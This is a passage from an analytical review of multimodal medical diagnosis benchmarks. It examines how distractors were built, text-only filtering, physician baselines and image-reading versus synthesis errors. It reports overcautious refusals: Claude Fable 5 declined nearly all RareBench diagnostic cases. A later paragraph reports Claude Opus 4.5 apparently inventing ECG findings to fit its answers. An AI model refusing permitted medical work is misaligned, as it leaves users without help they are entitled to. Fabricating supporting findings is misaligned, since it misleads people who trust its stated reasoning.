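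An open format can also handle patients with several diseases. Wei and colleagues had GPT-5 split each final diagnosis into separate diseases and label one as primary. They score models separately on finding the primary disease and on finding all the diseases. They write that 79% of the cases have two or more diagnoses, but their counts give 291 of 625, or 47%. The share of cases with two or more images is 79%, so they may have mixed up the two figures.

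MEDSYN has both an open task, which tests whether a model can name the right disease, and a multiple-choice task, which tests whether it can distinguish that disease from close alternatives. The multiple-choice task depends heavily on which alternatives are offered.

### Where the wrong options come from

For MEDSYN, GPT-5 wrote a differential diagnosis for each case and picked three distractors from it. It was instructed to choose diseases that differed subtly from the right answer, such as in site or tissue type, and to keep the four options similar in length and style. Chen and colleagues then looked for shortcuts that models could use and removed them over several rounds. Finally, clinicians checked that the evidence ruled out every distractor.

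The shortcut removal follows MicroVQA's method. In the *Mirage* experiments, models could still answer some MicroVQA questions without the images, so the method may not remove every shortcut. One may remain in the question about the bleeding boy, where the duplication cyst option is eight words long and the others are two or three. If it is the correct answer, a model could pick it for its length and detail.

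Yao and colleagues found this problem throughout their Eurorad material. The correct answer was the longest of the five options in over half of the cases, compared with 20% expected by chance, probably because authors describe the true diagnosis in detail and the alternatives in general terms. Models scored 5 to 10 points higher on the cases where the correct answer was longest. The team removed 706 cases in all, some to reduce this bias and others to balance the mix of diseases and types of imaging.

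Balancing the whole set doesn't remove the clue from every question. In one test case, an elderly patient has blood in the urine after an injury, and the answer is "Ureteropelvic junction laceration following blunt trauma". The differential also includes "Urinoma" and "Perinephric haematoma". The correct answer is longer than either and is the only entry that repeats the injury from the history.

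MedThinkVQA's test distractors all come from the differential diagnoses that radiologists published with their cases. This should make them more plausible than the wrong options that GPT-3.5 generated for OmniMedVQA. The team used only cases that listed at least five diagnoses. When a case listed too many, they kept the wrong answers that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, chose most often and filled any remaining places at random.

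Keeping the distractors that fool a model makes the questions harder, but it also tailors them to that model's mistakes. Other models from the same company may make similar mistakes, which would put the GPT-5 family at a disadvantage against Claude and Gemini. MEDSYN has a similar problem, because its distractors are diseases that GPT-5 identified as plausible and GPT-5.2 is one of the models it tests. Comparing OpenAI models' scores on the MedThinkVQA cases that needed trimming with their scores on the cases that didn't would show how much this affects the results.

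A model may also keep choosing a "wrong" option because the option is partly right. Yao and colleagues present a 26-year-old woman with three conditions in which a blood vessel presses on a neighbouring structure: superior mesenteric artery syndrome, nutcracker syndrome and May–Thurner syndrome. No option names all three. One names both nutcracker and May–Thurner syndromes, but GPT-5 chose another that names only superior mesenteric artery syndrome. The team treats this as a failure to combine the nine images.

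GPT-5 overlooked clear signs of the patient's other two conditions, but it chose a disease that she has. The only option that names more than one of her diseases leaves that one out. Selecting distractors by how often a model picks them tends to keep distractors that name a disease the patient has. MedReaMM's scoring would have given GPT-5 credit for one disease and recorded that it missed two.

### Removing questions that text can answer

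Yao and colleagues also removed cases that models could solve from the history and options alone. They gave every remaining case to four large text-only models and dropped the 1,074 that all four answered correctly. They then repeated this with four smaller models they had fine-tuned, and dropped another 180. The second round is a good idea because training a text-only model exposed the patterns in ReXVQA. The published removal counts don't account for the final total of 720, so they are best treated as approximate.

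Requiring all four models to succeed makes the filter lenient. If the text gave each model a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and the models' results were independent, all four would be right only 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and 76% of such questions would stay. Real models tend to succeed on the same questions, so the filter will remove more than 24% of them, but many will still get through.

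A strict filter such as B-Clean has the opposite problem, because it removes many sound questions that models answered correctly by luck. A compromise would be to run each model several times with the options reordered, as PMC-VQA did, and remove questions that most of the models usually get right.

When Yao and colleagues tested models without images, Qwen3.5-27B scored 38.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 36.5%. Guessing would produce 20%, and with 720 questions, chance can't explain the gap. Some of it may be sound reasoning from the history, and some may come from clues in the options. Yao and colleagues describe accuracy without images as close to guessing, which is true of only some models. Chen and colleagues report no text-only control for MEDSYN, so the corresponding figure for its questions is unknown.

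Even a perfect filter would change which patients the benchmark represents. It would remove those whose history is enough for a diagnosis, who made up most of the outpatients in Hampton's and Peterson's studies, and keep those whose history is vague or misleading. Filtering also makes images look more important. GPT-5's accuracy on MedThinkVQA rose from 33% with no images to 47% with four fifths of them. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark rewards using several views, but part of the rise probably comes from removing the cases in which the text was enough.

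## How well do models choose a diagnosis from mixed evidence?

Chen and colleagues tested 18 models on MEDSYN's two tasks: writing a ranked differential diagnosis and choosing the diagnosis from four options. Two senior physicians also completed the English cases. The leading models included the correct diagnosis in their lists more often than the physicians did, but chose it from the four options less often.

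### The English results

The table gives the physicians' scores and those of five of the models. The models received the evidence as pictures.

| | Listed the right diagnosis (%) | Chose the right option (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.6 | 60.5 | 28 |
| o3 | 86.2 | 64.1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.9 | 64.6 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6 | 62.8 | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.6 | 49.9 | 24 |
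| Two physicians | 77.1 | 72.1 | 5 |

With 398 cases, each choice score has a margin of error of about five points, so the order of the top four models could easily change. The physicians answered 30 more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.5, a lead that chance alone would rarely produce.

The combined figures for English and Chinese are less reliable. Qwen3-VL-8B's coverage rate is 62.5% in English and 39.2% in Chinese, but its reported overall rate is 66.1%, which is impossible. Only the five models in the table, out of 18, have overall rates that match their two subsets. Some English rates for weaker models may be wrong too. DeepSeek-VL2-3B has a coverage rate of 51.9%, so over half of its lists scored at least 4 out of 5. That would make its average score at least 2.08, but the reported average is 1.78.

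Scores by specialty are based on very few cases. Chen and colleagues report that three small medical models beat the five proprietary ones in cardiology and respiratory medicine, by 64% to 60%, and suggest that medical training gave the small models an advantage. The percentages imply that these specialties have only 13 cases combined, so the difference is about half a case.

Models also did worse at choosing a final diagnosis than at listing possible ones in an open-ended version. They wrote a final diagnosis based on their own differential, and GPT-5 scored it out of 5. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.52 for its lists and 3.47 for its final diagnoses, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 4.36 to 3.48. The five proprietary models fell by 0.85 on average. Misleading distractors can't explain this drop, because the open-ended version had no answer options.

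But some drop was inevitable, because a list is scored by its best entry and a final diagnosis taken from the list can at most equal that entry. A completely wrong list also scores 0, while a completely wrong final diagnosis scores 1, so the real drop is probably somewhat larger than the difference between the averages. DeepSeek-VL2-3B's average even rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.83.

### Does the gap measure synthesis?

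Chen and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that models can think of plausible diseases but can't combine different types of evidence to choose one. If so, models that reason better should have smaller gaps, but they don't. GPT-5.2 has the largest gap of all 18 models. Qwen3-VL-2B, which chose the right option only 30.9% of the time, has a gap of 21 points, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5.

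The gap between listing the right diagnosis and choosing it can also shrink because a model's lists get worse. On the 54 Chinese cases, Claude Opus 4.5's gap was only 6 points, close to the physicians' gap in English, but its choices were no better than in English and its coverage fell from 84.9% to 61.1%. Med-Mantis, a small medical model, listed the right diagnosis in 9.3% of Chinese cases and chose it in 25.9%, which is what guessing would produce. Chen and colleagues also attribute such results to guessing, so they don't show that Med-Mantis is better at synthesis than at listing diseases.

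These oddities arise because the two percentages measure different things. Guessing scores about 25% on the choice task and almost nothing on the list task, but the list task gives credit for near matches. The paper's main text describes a score of 4 as a "highly synonymous" condition, while the instructions to GPT-5 describe it as a "near-miss". The distractors are near misses by design, so the same disease could count as a success in a list and an error among the options. Suppose the six-month-old boy with bowel bleeding has a duplication cyst. A list that names only a Meckel diverticulum might score a 4 because the two conditions are so alike, but a model that chooses the Meckel diverticulum from the four options gets no credit.

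The average scores allow a rough estimate of how much near matches add to the gap. For GPT-5.2 to average 4.52 with a coverage rate of 88.6%, at least 63% of its lists must have named the exact diagnosis. If the lists that failed to cover the diagnosis scored 2 on average, the figure is about 75%, and counting only exact matches would cut GPT-5.2's gap from 28 points to about 14. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.5 named the exact diagnosis in about 66% of its lists, barely more than the 64.6% of cases in which it chose correctly. These estimates depend heavily on how the failed lists scored, but near matches could plausibly account for half the gap or more.

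The choice scores may also be lower because MEDSYN cuts off each case report at the expert's differential. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), which introduces a benchmark made from the same *NEJM* series, explains that the cases go on to describe the follow-up tests that lead to the final diagnosis. MEDSYN may therefore leave out the most decisive test, although clinicians who knew the answer judged the evidence sufficient. A missing test would help to explain why even the physicians got 28% of the questions wrong, but not why the models did worse, since both had the same evidence.

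### GPT-5 as question writer and judge

GPT-5 supplied the distractors and marked the lists. For related models, its distractors could lower the choice score and its marking could raise the list score, widening the gap between the two. The results fit this pattern, with gaps of 28 and 22 points for OpenAI's two models and 16 to 20 for the other three proprietary models. But even 16 points is more than three times the physicians' gap, so being related to GPT-5 can't fully explain the models' gaps.

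Removing shortcuts could have affected the comparison with physicians too, because the team edited out clues that helped models but not clues that help doctors. This is fair if the clues were non-medical, such as an option's length. If some reflected real medical knowledge, removing them made the questions harder for models in particular.

Chen and colleagues don't report how closely GPT-5's marks for the lists agree with doctors' marks. Wei and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that GPT-5 is a reasonable judge. They had it mark models' answers about diseases, descriptions of images and explanations of diagnoses, then asked three medical students to mark a sample. Agreement between GPT-5 and the students ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, slightly higher than agreement among the students. However, none of these tasks involved judging whether one disease is close enough to another to count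 as a match.

Having several models and some doctors write the distractors would be a simple way to reduce the problem. If GPT-5.2's gap then fell to the level of Gemini's, GPT-5's involvement probably caused the difference.

### What the physicians' result shows

The physician baseline comes from two volunteers with 35 and 41 years of clinical experience. They worked without internet access and saw the same histories and pictures as the models. For each case, they wrote their differential diagnosis before seeing the four options, then selected an option. Chen and colleagues call the resulting 72.1% a mean, but the appendix states that the two physicians agreed on a single answer to each question, so readers cannot tell how much they differed or how well either would have done alone.

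The two physicians agreed on their answers, which may have helped them because each could catch the other's mistakes, while each model worked alone. The physicians may also have been unusually good, or unusually weak in some of the 17 specialties that MEDSYN covers. They had to type their lists of diagnoses by hand, which may have kept the lists short. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, and the paper doesn't report how long anyone's lists were, so the models' lead on the list task could partly come from longer lists.

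The physicians' result is still informative because they faced the same mismatch between the tasks. Like the models, they could earn credit for near matches in their lists but then had to choose between very similar diseases. The options could remind them of a diagnosis they had missed, so their small gap doesn't mean that they nearly always chose a diagnosis they had listed.

We can allow for this by assuming that the physicians and models guessed at random whenever the right diagnosis was missing from their list. The physicians would then have chosen correctly in about 86% of the cases where they had listed the diagnosis, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 65% for GPT-5.2. If the physicians instead got half of the unlisted diagnoses right, their figure would fall to 79%, still higher than either model's. A table showing how often each model listed the diagnosis but chose wrongly,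 or chose correctly without having listed it, would make these assumptions unnecessary.

The physicians seem to have used the evidence better than the models when choosing a diagnosis, and at least some of the questions the models got wrong were answerable from the material provided. This supports a weaker version of Chen and colleagues' claim: the models left useful evidence unused, though the size of the gap doesn't show how much. The gap also doesn't show that combining the evidence was the difficult part, because a model that misreads a biopsy will choose badly however well it reasons. Models improved substantially when expert-written findings replaced the images. The open-ended version would be a cleaner test because it has no distractors, but the physicians didn't take it.

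In other studies, doctors did far worse than models. Wei and colleagues gave three gastroenterologists 46 multiple-choice questions made from MedReaMM's digestive cases. The doctors scored 10.9%, against 47.8% for GPT-4.1 and 43.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both the doctors and the models received experts' descriptions of the images, so the doctors didn't need to be good at reading scans. The distractors came from models' wrong answers, which should have made the test harder for models.

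A score of 10.9%, or five questions out of 46, is so low that the test itself may be flawed. Nineteen questions had more than one right answer and gave credit only if all of them were selected, but the other 27 had a single answer. If those had four options each, which the paper doesn't specify, random guessing would get about seven of them right. The paper attributes the doctors' low scores to rare diseases and problems outside their specialty, and cautions against treating the result as a general measure of doctors' ability.

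*Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge* also reports much higher accuracy for models than for physicians on the *NEJM* image quiz. There were about 15 times as many cases that Claude 3.7 got right and physicians got wrong as the reverse. Because baselines vary this much, MEDSYN's result is best read as a comparison with two particular doctors on one set of cases.

### MedReaMM's ranked lists

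In MedReaMM, each model ranks ten diseases. Wei and colleagues report how often the main diagnosis comes first, which measures choosing, and how often it appears anywhere on the list, which measures listing. Both measures use the same marking rule and there are no distractors, so they can be compared directly. The table shows the percentages for some of the 23 models, with answers matched by either disease codes or the similarity of the names.

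| Model | First, by code | Top five, by code | Top ten, by code | First, by similarity | Top ten, by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 43.5 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.6 | 60.0 | 63.2 | 39.5 | 52.2 |
| o1 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 61.3 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.7 | 54.2 | 58.1 | 35.5 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.4 | 56.0 | 61.9 | 34.1 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31.0 | 41.4 | 43.5 | 28.5 | 38.6 |
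| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.1 | 22.4 | 23.2 | 13.1 | 18.4 |

When Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the right disease, it ranked it first 76% of the time, as scored by code matching. The far weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 74% of the time. Across all 23 models, the rate ranges from 51% to 80% and doesn't rise consistently with overall performance. The stronger models do better on these cases mainly because they list the right disease more often. MEDSYN's emphasis is nearly the opposite, because listing the right disease looks like the easy part there.

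The comparison isn't perfect, because stronger models also list the right disease in harder cases, where ranking it first is more difficult. The ranked lists also have no physician baseline. Doctors surely rank the right disease below first place sometimes too, so it is hard to say whether 76% is poor.

Wei and colleagues told models that the condition was rare in each of 180 rare-disease cases. With this hint, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 had the main diagnosis among its top five rose from 52.2% to 58.9%, though GPT-4.1 gained only about one point. The hint added nothing about the patient's test results, so Claude Sonnet 4 must already have been able to identify some of these diseases but ranked them too low, perhaps because it gave common diseases the extra weight they would deserve in an ordinary clinic.

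Patients with several diseases were harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten guesses included all of a patient's diagnoses in only 47.8% of cases, when scored by code matching. One patient was a 35-year-old woman who had had repeated pneumonia for four years. Her CT scan showed a pulmonary sequestration, a piece of lung tissue that isn't properly connected to the airways. Microscopy showed colonies of the bacteria that cause actinomycosis, a slow-growing infection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and other strong models identified the sequestration, but no model identified the infection. The history and scan were enough to diagnose the sequestration, but diagnosing the infection required the microscope slide, so a model that ignored or misread the slide could still get credit for the main disease.

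A model can rank high on MedReaMM without reading images. OpenAI's o3-mini, which can't take images, listed the main diagnosis in 59.0% of cases by code matching, the fifth-highest rate. The histories are long and include laboratory results as text, so o3-mini may have reached many of these diagnoses by sound reasoning from the written evidence.

The percentages from MEDSYN and MedReaMM can't be compared directly, because the benchmarks differ in scoring rules, number of images per case, the form of laboratory results and how strictly reviewers screened cases. Such differences can affect scores a lot. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's list coverage, for example, is 55.9% on MEDSYN's English cases but 23.2% on MedReaMM. Choosing from four options is also easier than ranking the right disease first without options, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 62.8% on MEDSYN isn't a better result than its 51.5% on MedReaMM.

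The rankings are easier to compare. Six models were tested on both benchmarks, and they rank in the same order on MEDSYN's English lists and choices as on MedReaMM's code-matched scores for the main diagnosis. From best to worst, they are Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Qwen3-VL-8B, the medical model Lingshu-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Newer models

Newer versions have replaced all the leading models in these experiments. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published scores on MEDSYN or MedReaMM for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. It is therefore unknown whether the physicians would still choose diagnoses better than the best current models.

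Results on the older MedXpertQA MM suggest that newer models might outperform physicians on MEDSYN. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.9% on MedXpertQA MM's public questions in the *Mirage* experiments, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 83.5% according to Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. A similar gain on MEDSYN would raise Gemini's score from 62.8% to about 80%, above the physicians' 72.1%.

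But public scores may exaggerate the progress. Mercor also tested models on 200 new questions that extend the benchmark. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 62.7% on them, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 79.5% on the public questions to 64.7%, and Claude Opus 5 from 79.8% to 64.1%. The new questions may simply be harder, or the models may have encountered the public ones in training. MEDSYN's cases are also published, so a new model could score high on them partly because it encountered them in training.

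Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests some of the newest models on reasoning over long, fragmented medical records. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 41.7%. The test requires combining information from many documents, but it is designed to assess the review of insurance and healthcare claims, so it is weak evidence of how well models choose a diagnosis from scans and biopsies.

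Refusals could complicate a rerun of either benchmark. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, refused 8.0% of a sample of MedXpertQA MM questions. On RareBench, which asks for ten ranked diagnoses as MedReaMM does, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, and a more neutral prompt recovered only 104 answers. It answered more often about adult autoimmune diseases, such as granulomatosis with polyangiitis, than about inherited metabolic diseases in children. If Fable 5.2 behaves similarly, researchers will need to count its refusals separately, because marking them as wrong would confuse declining to answer with failing to reach the diagnosis.

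## Do models fail at reading the images or at combining the findings?

A model can miss a diagnosis because it misread the biopsy, or because it read everything correctly and drew the wrong conclusion. Both errors count as the same wrong answer in MEDSYN. Researchers can separate them by replacing each image with a specialist's written description and asking the same question again. If accuracy rises sharply, the model was getting some answers wrong because it misread the images. If accuracy hardly changes, the problem is more likely to be the model's medical knowledge or how it combines findings.

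### Putting MEDSYN's images into words

Chen and colleagues ran this experiment with nine models on the four-option task, using the 398 English cases. They kept the history the same and replaced the scans, slides, photographs and laboratory tables with expert-written findings. All nine models improved, by 11 to 19 points. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Correct with images (%) | Correct with written findings (%) | Gain (points) | Reduction in errors (%) |
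|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 64.1 | 75.4 | 11.3 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.5 | 75.1 | 14.7 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.2 | 65.8 | 17.6 | 34 |
| InternVL3-78B | 44.7 | 63.8 | 19.1 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.2 | 59.0 | 18.8 | 32 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 38.7 | 52.3 | 13.6 | 22 |

o3 and GPT-5.2 score higher with written findings than the physicians did with the images (72.1%), but written findings would probably have raised the physicians' score too. The models' lead is also only 12 or 13 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

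Even so, the result weakens the claim that synthesis is the models' main failure. A model given written findings still has to weigh the history against the blood results, the scan and the biopsy. If models were bad at that, o3 shouldn't come close to the physicians' score. Chen and colleagues' abstract presents the gap between listing and choosing as a failure of synthesis, but some of that gap probably comes from misreading the images, and the body of the paper does call visual understanding a major bottleneck.

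Most errors remain even when models are given the written findings. o3 still gets 98 of the 398 questions wrong, and no model's errors fell by more than 37%. Some remaining errors may be failures to combine evidence. Others will come from gaps in medical knowledge, details that the written findings omit, or questions that nobody could answer reliably from the material.

### Why the two inputs aren't equivalent

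A specialist who describes a scan has already decided which details matter, so a model given the written findings doesn't have to search several images for the important one. The findings can also include comparisons with scans from earlier dates, in which case the specialist has already done part of the work of combining evidence.

The captions that went into the findings have the same problem as PMC-VQA's: their authors knew how the case had ended.

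Some of the gain may also have little to do with medical images, because in the written version the model no longer has to read numbers off pictures of laboratory tables. Chen and colleagues report only the overall gain, which could come partly from fewer misread numbers and partly from fewer errors in reading tissue.

Written findings can also make a question harder. If the specialist didn't mention the feature that separates two similar diseases, the model can no longer find it. On balance, the experiment probably overstates how much misreading images lowers the models' accuracy, because the specialists selected and interpreted so much of the evidence for them. A cleaner version would use descriptions by radiologists and pathologists who each saw one image and knew nothing else about the patient. Physicians would answer from the same descriptions as the models.

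### MedThinkVQA's results

The gains were much larger on MedThinkVQA, the benchmark made from Eurorad's radiology teaching cases. Its questions have five options, so guessing scores 20%. Given the history and images, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 57.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at about 55% and GPT-5.2 at 54.9%. The best open model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 52.2%, while the medical model MedGemma-27B scored 31.8%. Newer versions have since replaced the leading models. Two clinicians, a radiologist and a surgeon, answered 74 of 96 randomly chosen cases correctly (77%) from the same material. The margin of error is about eight points, so they were clearly ahead of the models.

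Yao and colleagues then gave four models extra text on 200 random cases, along with the images, which the models did not get in MEDSYN's version of the test. The text was either a caption for each image or a summary of all the imaging in the case, and came from either the specialists who published the case or the model itself. The accuracies below are calculated from the gains and ratios that Yao and colleagues report.

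| Model | Images only (%) | With expert summary (%) | Gain (points) | Change with the model's own text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.5 | 87.5 | 42.0 | −7.0 to −9.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5 | 85.0 | 41.5 | −6.5 to −12.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 31.5 | 82.0 | 50.5 | −3.0 to −6.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 35.0 | 76.5 | 41.5 | −3.5 to −12.5 |

The small GPT-5-nano does far better with an expert summary than GPT-5 does without one. When both models have the summary, the gap between them shrinks from 14 points to 5.5, which suggests that most of GPT-5's advantage comes from reading the images better.

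All four models did worse when they wrote the text themselves, though one might expect no change, since a model's own summary contains nothing it couldn't already get from the images. MedGemma-27B fell to 22.5%, close to guessing. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models' descriptions often leave out the side of the body, the exact location or the pattern of an abnormality, and that the models then rely on their own mistakes. They cite the low overlap in wording between the models' descriptions and the experts'. This is weak support, since two radiologists would also word things differently, but the drop in accuracy is stronger evidence.

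A model given an expert caption for each image no longer has to read the images but still has to combine the findings. The summary also does some of the combining for it. Models scored 8 to 15 points higher with the summary than with the captions, so the captions alone must have added at least 26 points, or about two thirds of the full gain. If these figures are taken at face value, the models lost more points to reading the images than to combining the findings.

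### Does the summary give away the diagnosis?

A gain of over 40 points should raise suspicion when the largest in MEDSYN was 19. In one case, the elderly patient's diagnosis is "Ureteropelvic junction laceration following blunt trauma", a tear where the kidney meets the tube that leads to the bladder. The expert summary describes urine leaking from a breach at the ureteropelvic junction and mentions the stent placed to treat it, so a model given this summary only has to match it to the right option.

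Yao and colleagues describe the summaries as "diagnosis-oriented". Their check for label leakage covered the patient's history, the only text models are given in the ordinary test. The summaries come from the "Imaging Findings" section of each Eurorad case, and another team has looked for leaks there.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, tested text-only models on the histories and imaging findings of Eurorad cases. They first used a language model, Llama-3-70B, to flag every case whose description explicitly stated the diagnosis. It flagged 2,894 of 4,827 cases (60%). Yao and colleagues found that far fewer of the patients' histories stated the diagnosis, so in most of the flagged cases it probably appeared in the imaging findings.

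A rough calculation shows how much leaked diagnoses could inflate the gains. Suppose 120 of the 200 summaries (60%) named the diagnosis and GPT-5 got all of those cases right. It answered 175 cases correctly in total, so it got 55 of the other 80 right, or 69%. That is a gain of 23 points over its 45.5% from images alone, instead of 42. The same calculation gives gains of 24 points for GPT-5-nano, 19 for GPT-5-mini and 6 for MedGemma-27B. The true share of summaries naming the diagnosis could be quite different, because MedThinkVQA's test cases went through other filters and Llama may have flagged too many. But the corrected gains are close to MEDSYN's, and repeating the experiment without the flagged summaries would take little effort.

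Even after Kim and colleagues removed the cases flagged for leaks, GPT-4o had the right diagnosis among its top three in 79.6% of the remaining 1,933. They warn that this figure may be too high because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the diagnosis. On 60 unpublished brain MRI cases from a hospital, which the model is very unlikely to have seen in training, it scored 76.7%, while two radiologists scored 75.0% and 83.3%. So even a model from 2024 could often reach the diagnosis once a person had read the scan for it.

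### More images and faulty steps

Yao and colleagues also varied how many of each case's images the models saw. Accuracy generally rose with more images, but the gain differed a lot between models. InternVL3.5-38B went from 24.0% with no images to 40.7% with all of them, while the small MedGemma 1.5 4B only went from 23.2% to 29.6%. Another small model, Lingshu-I-8B, answered 209 of the 720 questions correctly whether it saw none of the images or three fifths of them, so it was probably ignoring them.

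A rise like this can happen even if a model doesn't combine images. If one image is enough for the diagnosis, showing more images makes the model more likely to see that one. The shape of the curve is better evidence. If a diagnosis depended on two particular images together and the researchers hid images at random, showing half of the images would include both only about a quarter of the time, so most of the improvement should come after that point. GPT-5 instead gained 10.6 points from the first two fifths of the images and 4.2 from the next two fifths. Either many of the images can substitute for one another, or GPT-5 fails on the cases that require particular images together.

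Errors in the models' explanations also suggest a problem with image reading. Two medical experts checked 202 steps from the explanations for 50 cases and found 44 faulty ones, of which 34 (77%) involved misunderstanding an image and 10 involved poor reasoning. GPT-5 classified the errors in a larger set with 1,509 faulty steps, attributing 64% to image errors, 39% to reasoning and 24% to medical knowledge, with some steps counted more than once. The two experts agreed closely with each other and fairly closely with GPT-5.

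The 77% is ambiguous because an "image understanding" error can mean missing image evidence as well as misreading it. If a model describes the CT scan correctly but never mentions the microscope slide, that could count as an image error, although the model might have failed to combine the findings. The paper's abstract groups image reading with "cross-view integration". Most steps in explanations of radiology cases also probably describe images, which gives a model more chances to make image errors. It would be better to compare the error rate for image-reading steps with the error rate for reasoning steps.

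### Does more reasoning help?

If combining findings were the main problem, more time to reason should help, and on MedThinkVQA it did help some models. GPT-5.2's score rose from 49.6% with no reasoning to 54.9% with the maximum, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 45.0% to 50.6%. But Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell slightly, and the small Qwen3.5-0.8B's fell from 31.4% to 21.0%, which is about chance. Yao and colleagues think weak models misread the images and then build on the mistake.

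*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) describes a more direct test of this idea. Asking models to reason step by step raised their scores on general image benchmarks but lowered them on medical ones. Adding good descriptions of the medical images made up for much of the loss. A stronger model wrote those descriptions, so they are less likely than Eurorad's summaries to reflect knowledge of how the case ended.

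More recent models show a similar pattern. *Sage-Med* (2026) compares eight reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Sol, with 21 others. The reasoning models did better on every benchmark of medical knowledge, text comprehension and reasoning, and led by an average of 16 points on knowledge. On questions with several images, they scored 50.1% and the others scored 53.1%. The comparison is loose because the two groups contain different models, but four pairs of Qwen3-VL models that differ only in their reasoning mode show much the same pattern.

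Models also make visual errors outside medicine. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, although only 58% of the questions had images. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its reliability score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision questions.

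However, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that at least one model got wrong. Counting mugs also differs greatly from recognising a granuloma. Still, the results make it less likely that models struggle with medical images only because they have had too little medical training.

### MedReaMM's three tests

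Wei and colleagues tried to measure the parts of diagnosis separately. They gave nine models three extra tests, which GPT-5 scored out of 100, and compared the scores with how often each model listed the main diagnosis among its top five.

The knowledge test covered the causes, symptoms, tests and treatments of 90 diseases, with a senior physician's notes as the answer key. For image understanding, the models described 100 images and what could be inferred from them. For evidence integration, they received a patient's records, images and captions and had to explain how the evidence led to the diagnosis.

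All three scores rose with diagnostic performance. This is weak evidence of which skill limits the models, because generally stronger models tend to do better at everything, and nine models are too few to separate the effects.

A bigger problem with the integration test is that the model is told the correct diagnosis. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and call the task "post-hoc rationalization". It measures whether a model can build a case for a known answer. A model that does this well could still be poor at deciding which of several diseases the evidence supports, as a doctor must with a new patient.

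The image test may also have given models the answers. The paper states that models saw each image "together with its original caption", and it uses the detailed captions as the answer key. Elsewhere, "original" refers to those same detailed captions. Wei and colleagues may instead have meant the shortened captions from the main benchmark, which give only basic facts such as the type of scan.

With that caveat, describing an image well was evidently not enough to reach the right diagnosis. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 79.8 for image understanding, almost level with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81.9, but only 59.7 for disease knowledge. It had the main diagnosis among its top five in 38.9% of cases, compared with about 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

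### In defence of single-image tests

If models fail mainly because they misread images, then VQA-RAD and its successors test the skill that matters most at the moment. Testing how well a model weighs a scan against a biopsy is of little use if it can't read either. Small improvements in reading single images can also greatly increase how often a model reads a whole case correctly. Suppose a diagnosis depends on four images and a model reads each one correctly 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will read all four correctly in 41% of cases. At 95% per image, that rises to 81%, even if its reasoning doesn't improve.

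*RadSight* (2026) also concludes that failures on complex tasks often begin with poor perception. It traces these failures by simplifying the task in steps, from writing a radiology report to making a diagnosis to describing a single abnormality. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) reports an even wider gap between text and images in older models, with accuracy above 90% on some text questions but around 30% on image recognition, which is no better than guessing. A developer trying to fix such a model will learn more from a wrong answer about one X-ray than from a wrong diagnosis based on eight images.

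This is a good argument for keeping single-image tests, but they still don't test diagnosis, because they can't show whether a model correctly combines an accurate reading with other findings. In the invented lung case, a perfect description of the nodules would still leave tuberculosis as likely as granulomatosis with polyangiitis. Even the best models on MEDSYN got about a quarter of the questions wrong after experts had interpreted the images for them.

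Single-image questions also test a fairly easy kind of image reading. A question such as "Is the heart enlarged?" specifies where to look and what to look for. In a whole case, the model has to detect the enlarged heart without being asked about it, and whether the enlargement matters may depend on a blood test.

A model can be good at reading a signal but poor at diagnosing from it, or the reverse. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (2026) scores the two skills separately on recordings of the heart's electrical activity. OpenTSLM, a language model built for such signals, described them accurately but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret them. Claude Opus 4.5 often gave the right diagnosis while describing the signal wrongly, which suggests that it was inventing findings to fit its answer. A test that scores only the diagnosis would miss those errors, and OpenTSLM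 would score higher than Claude on a test of reading alone.

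## How can one tell which evidence a model used?

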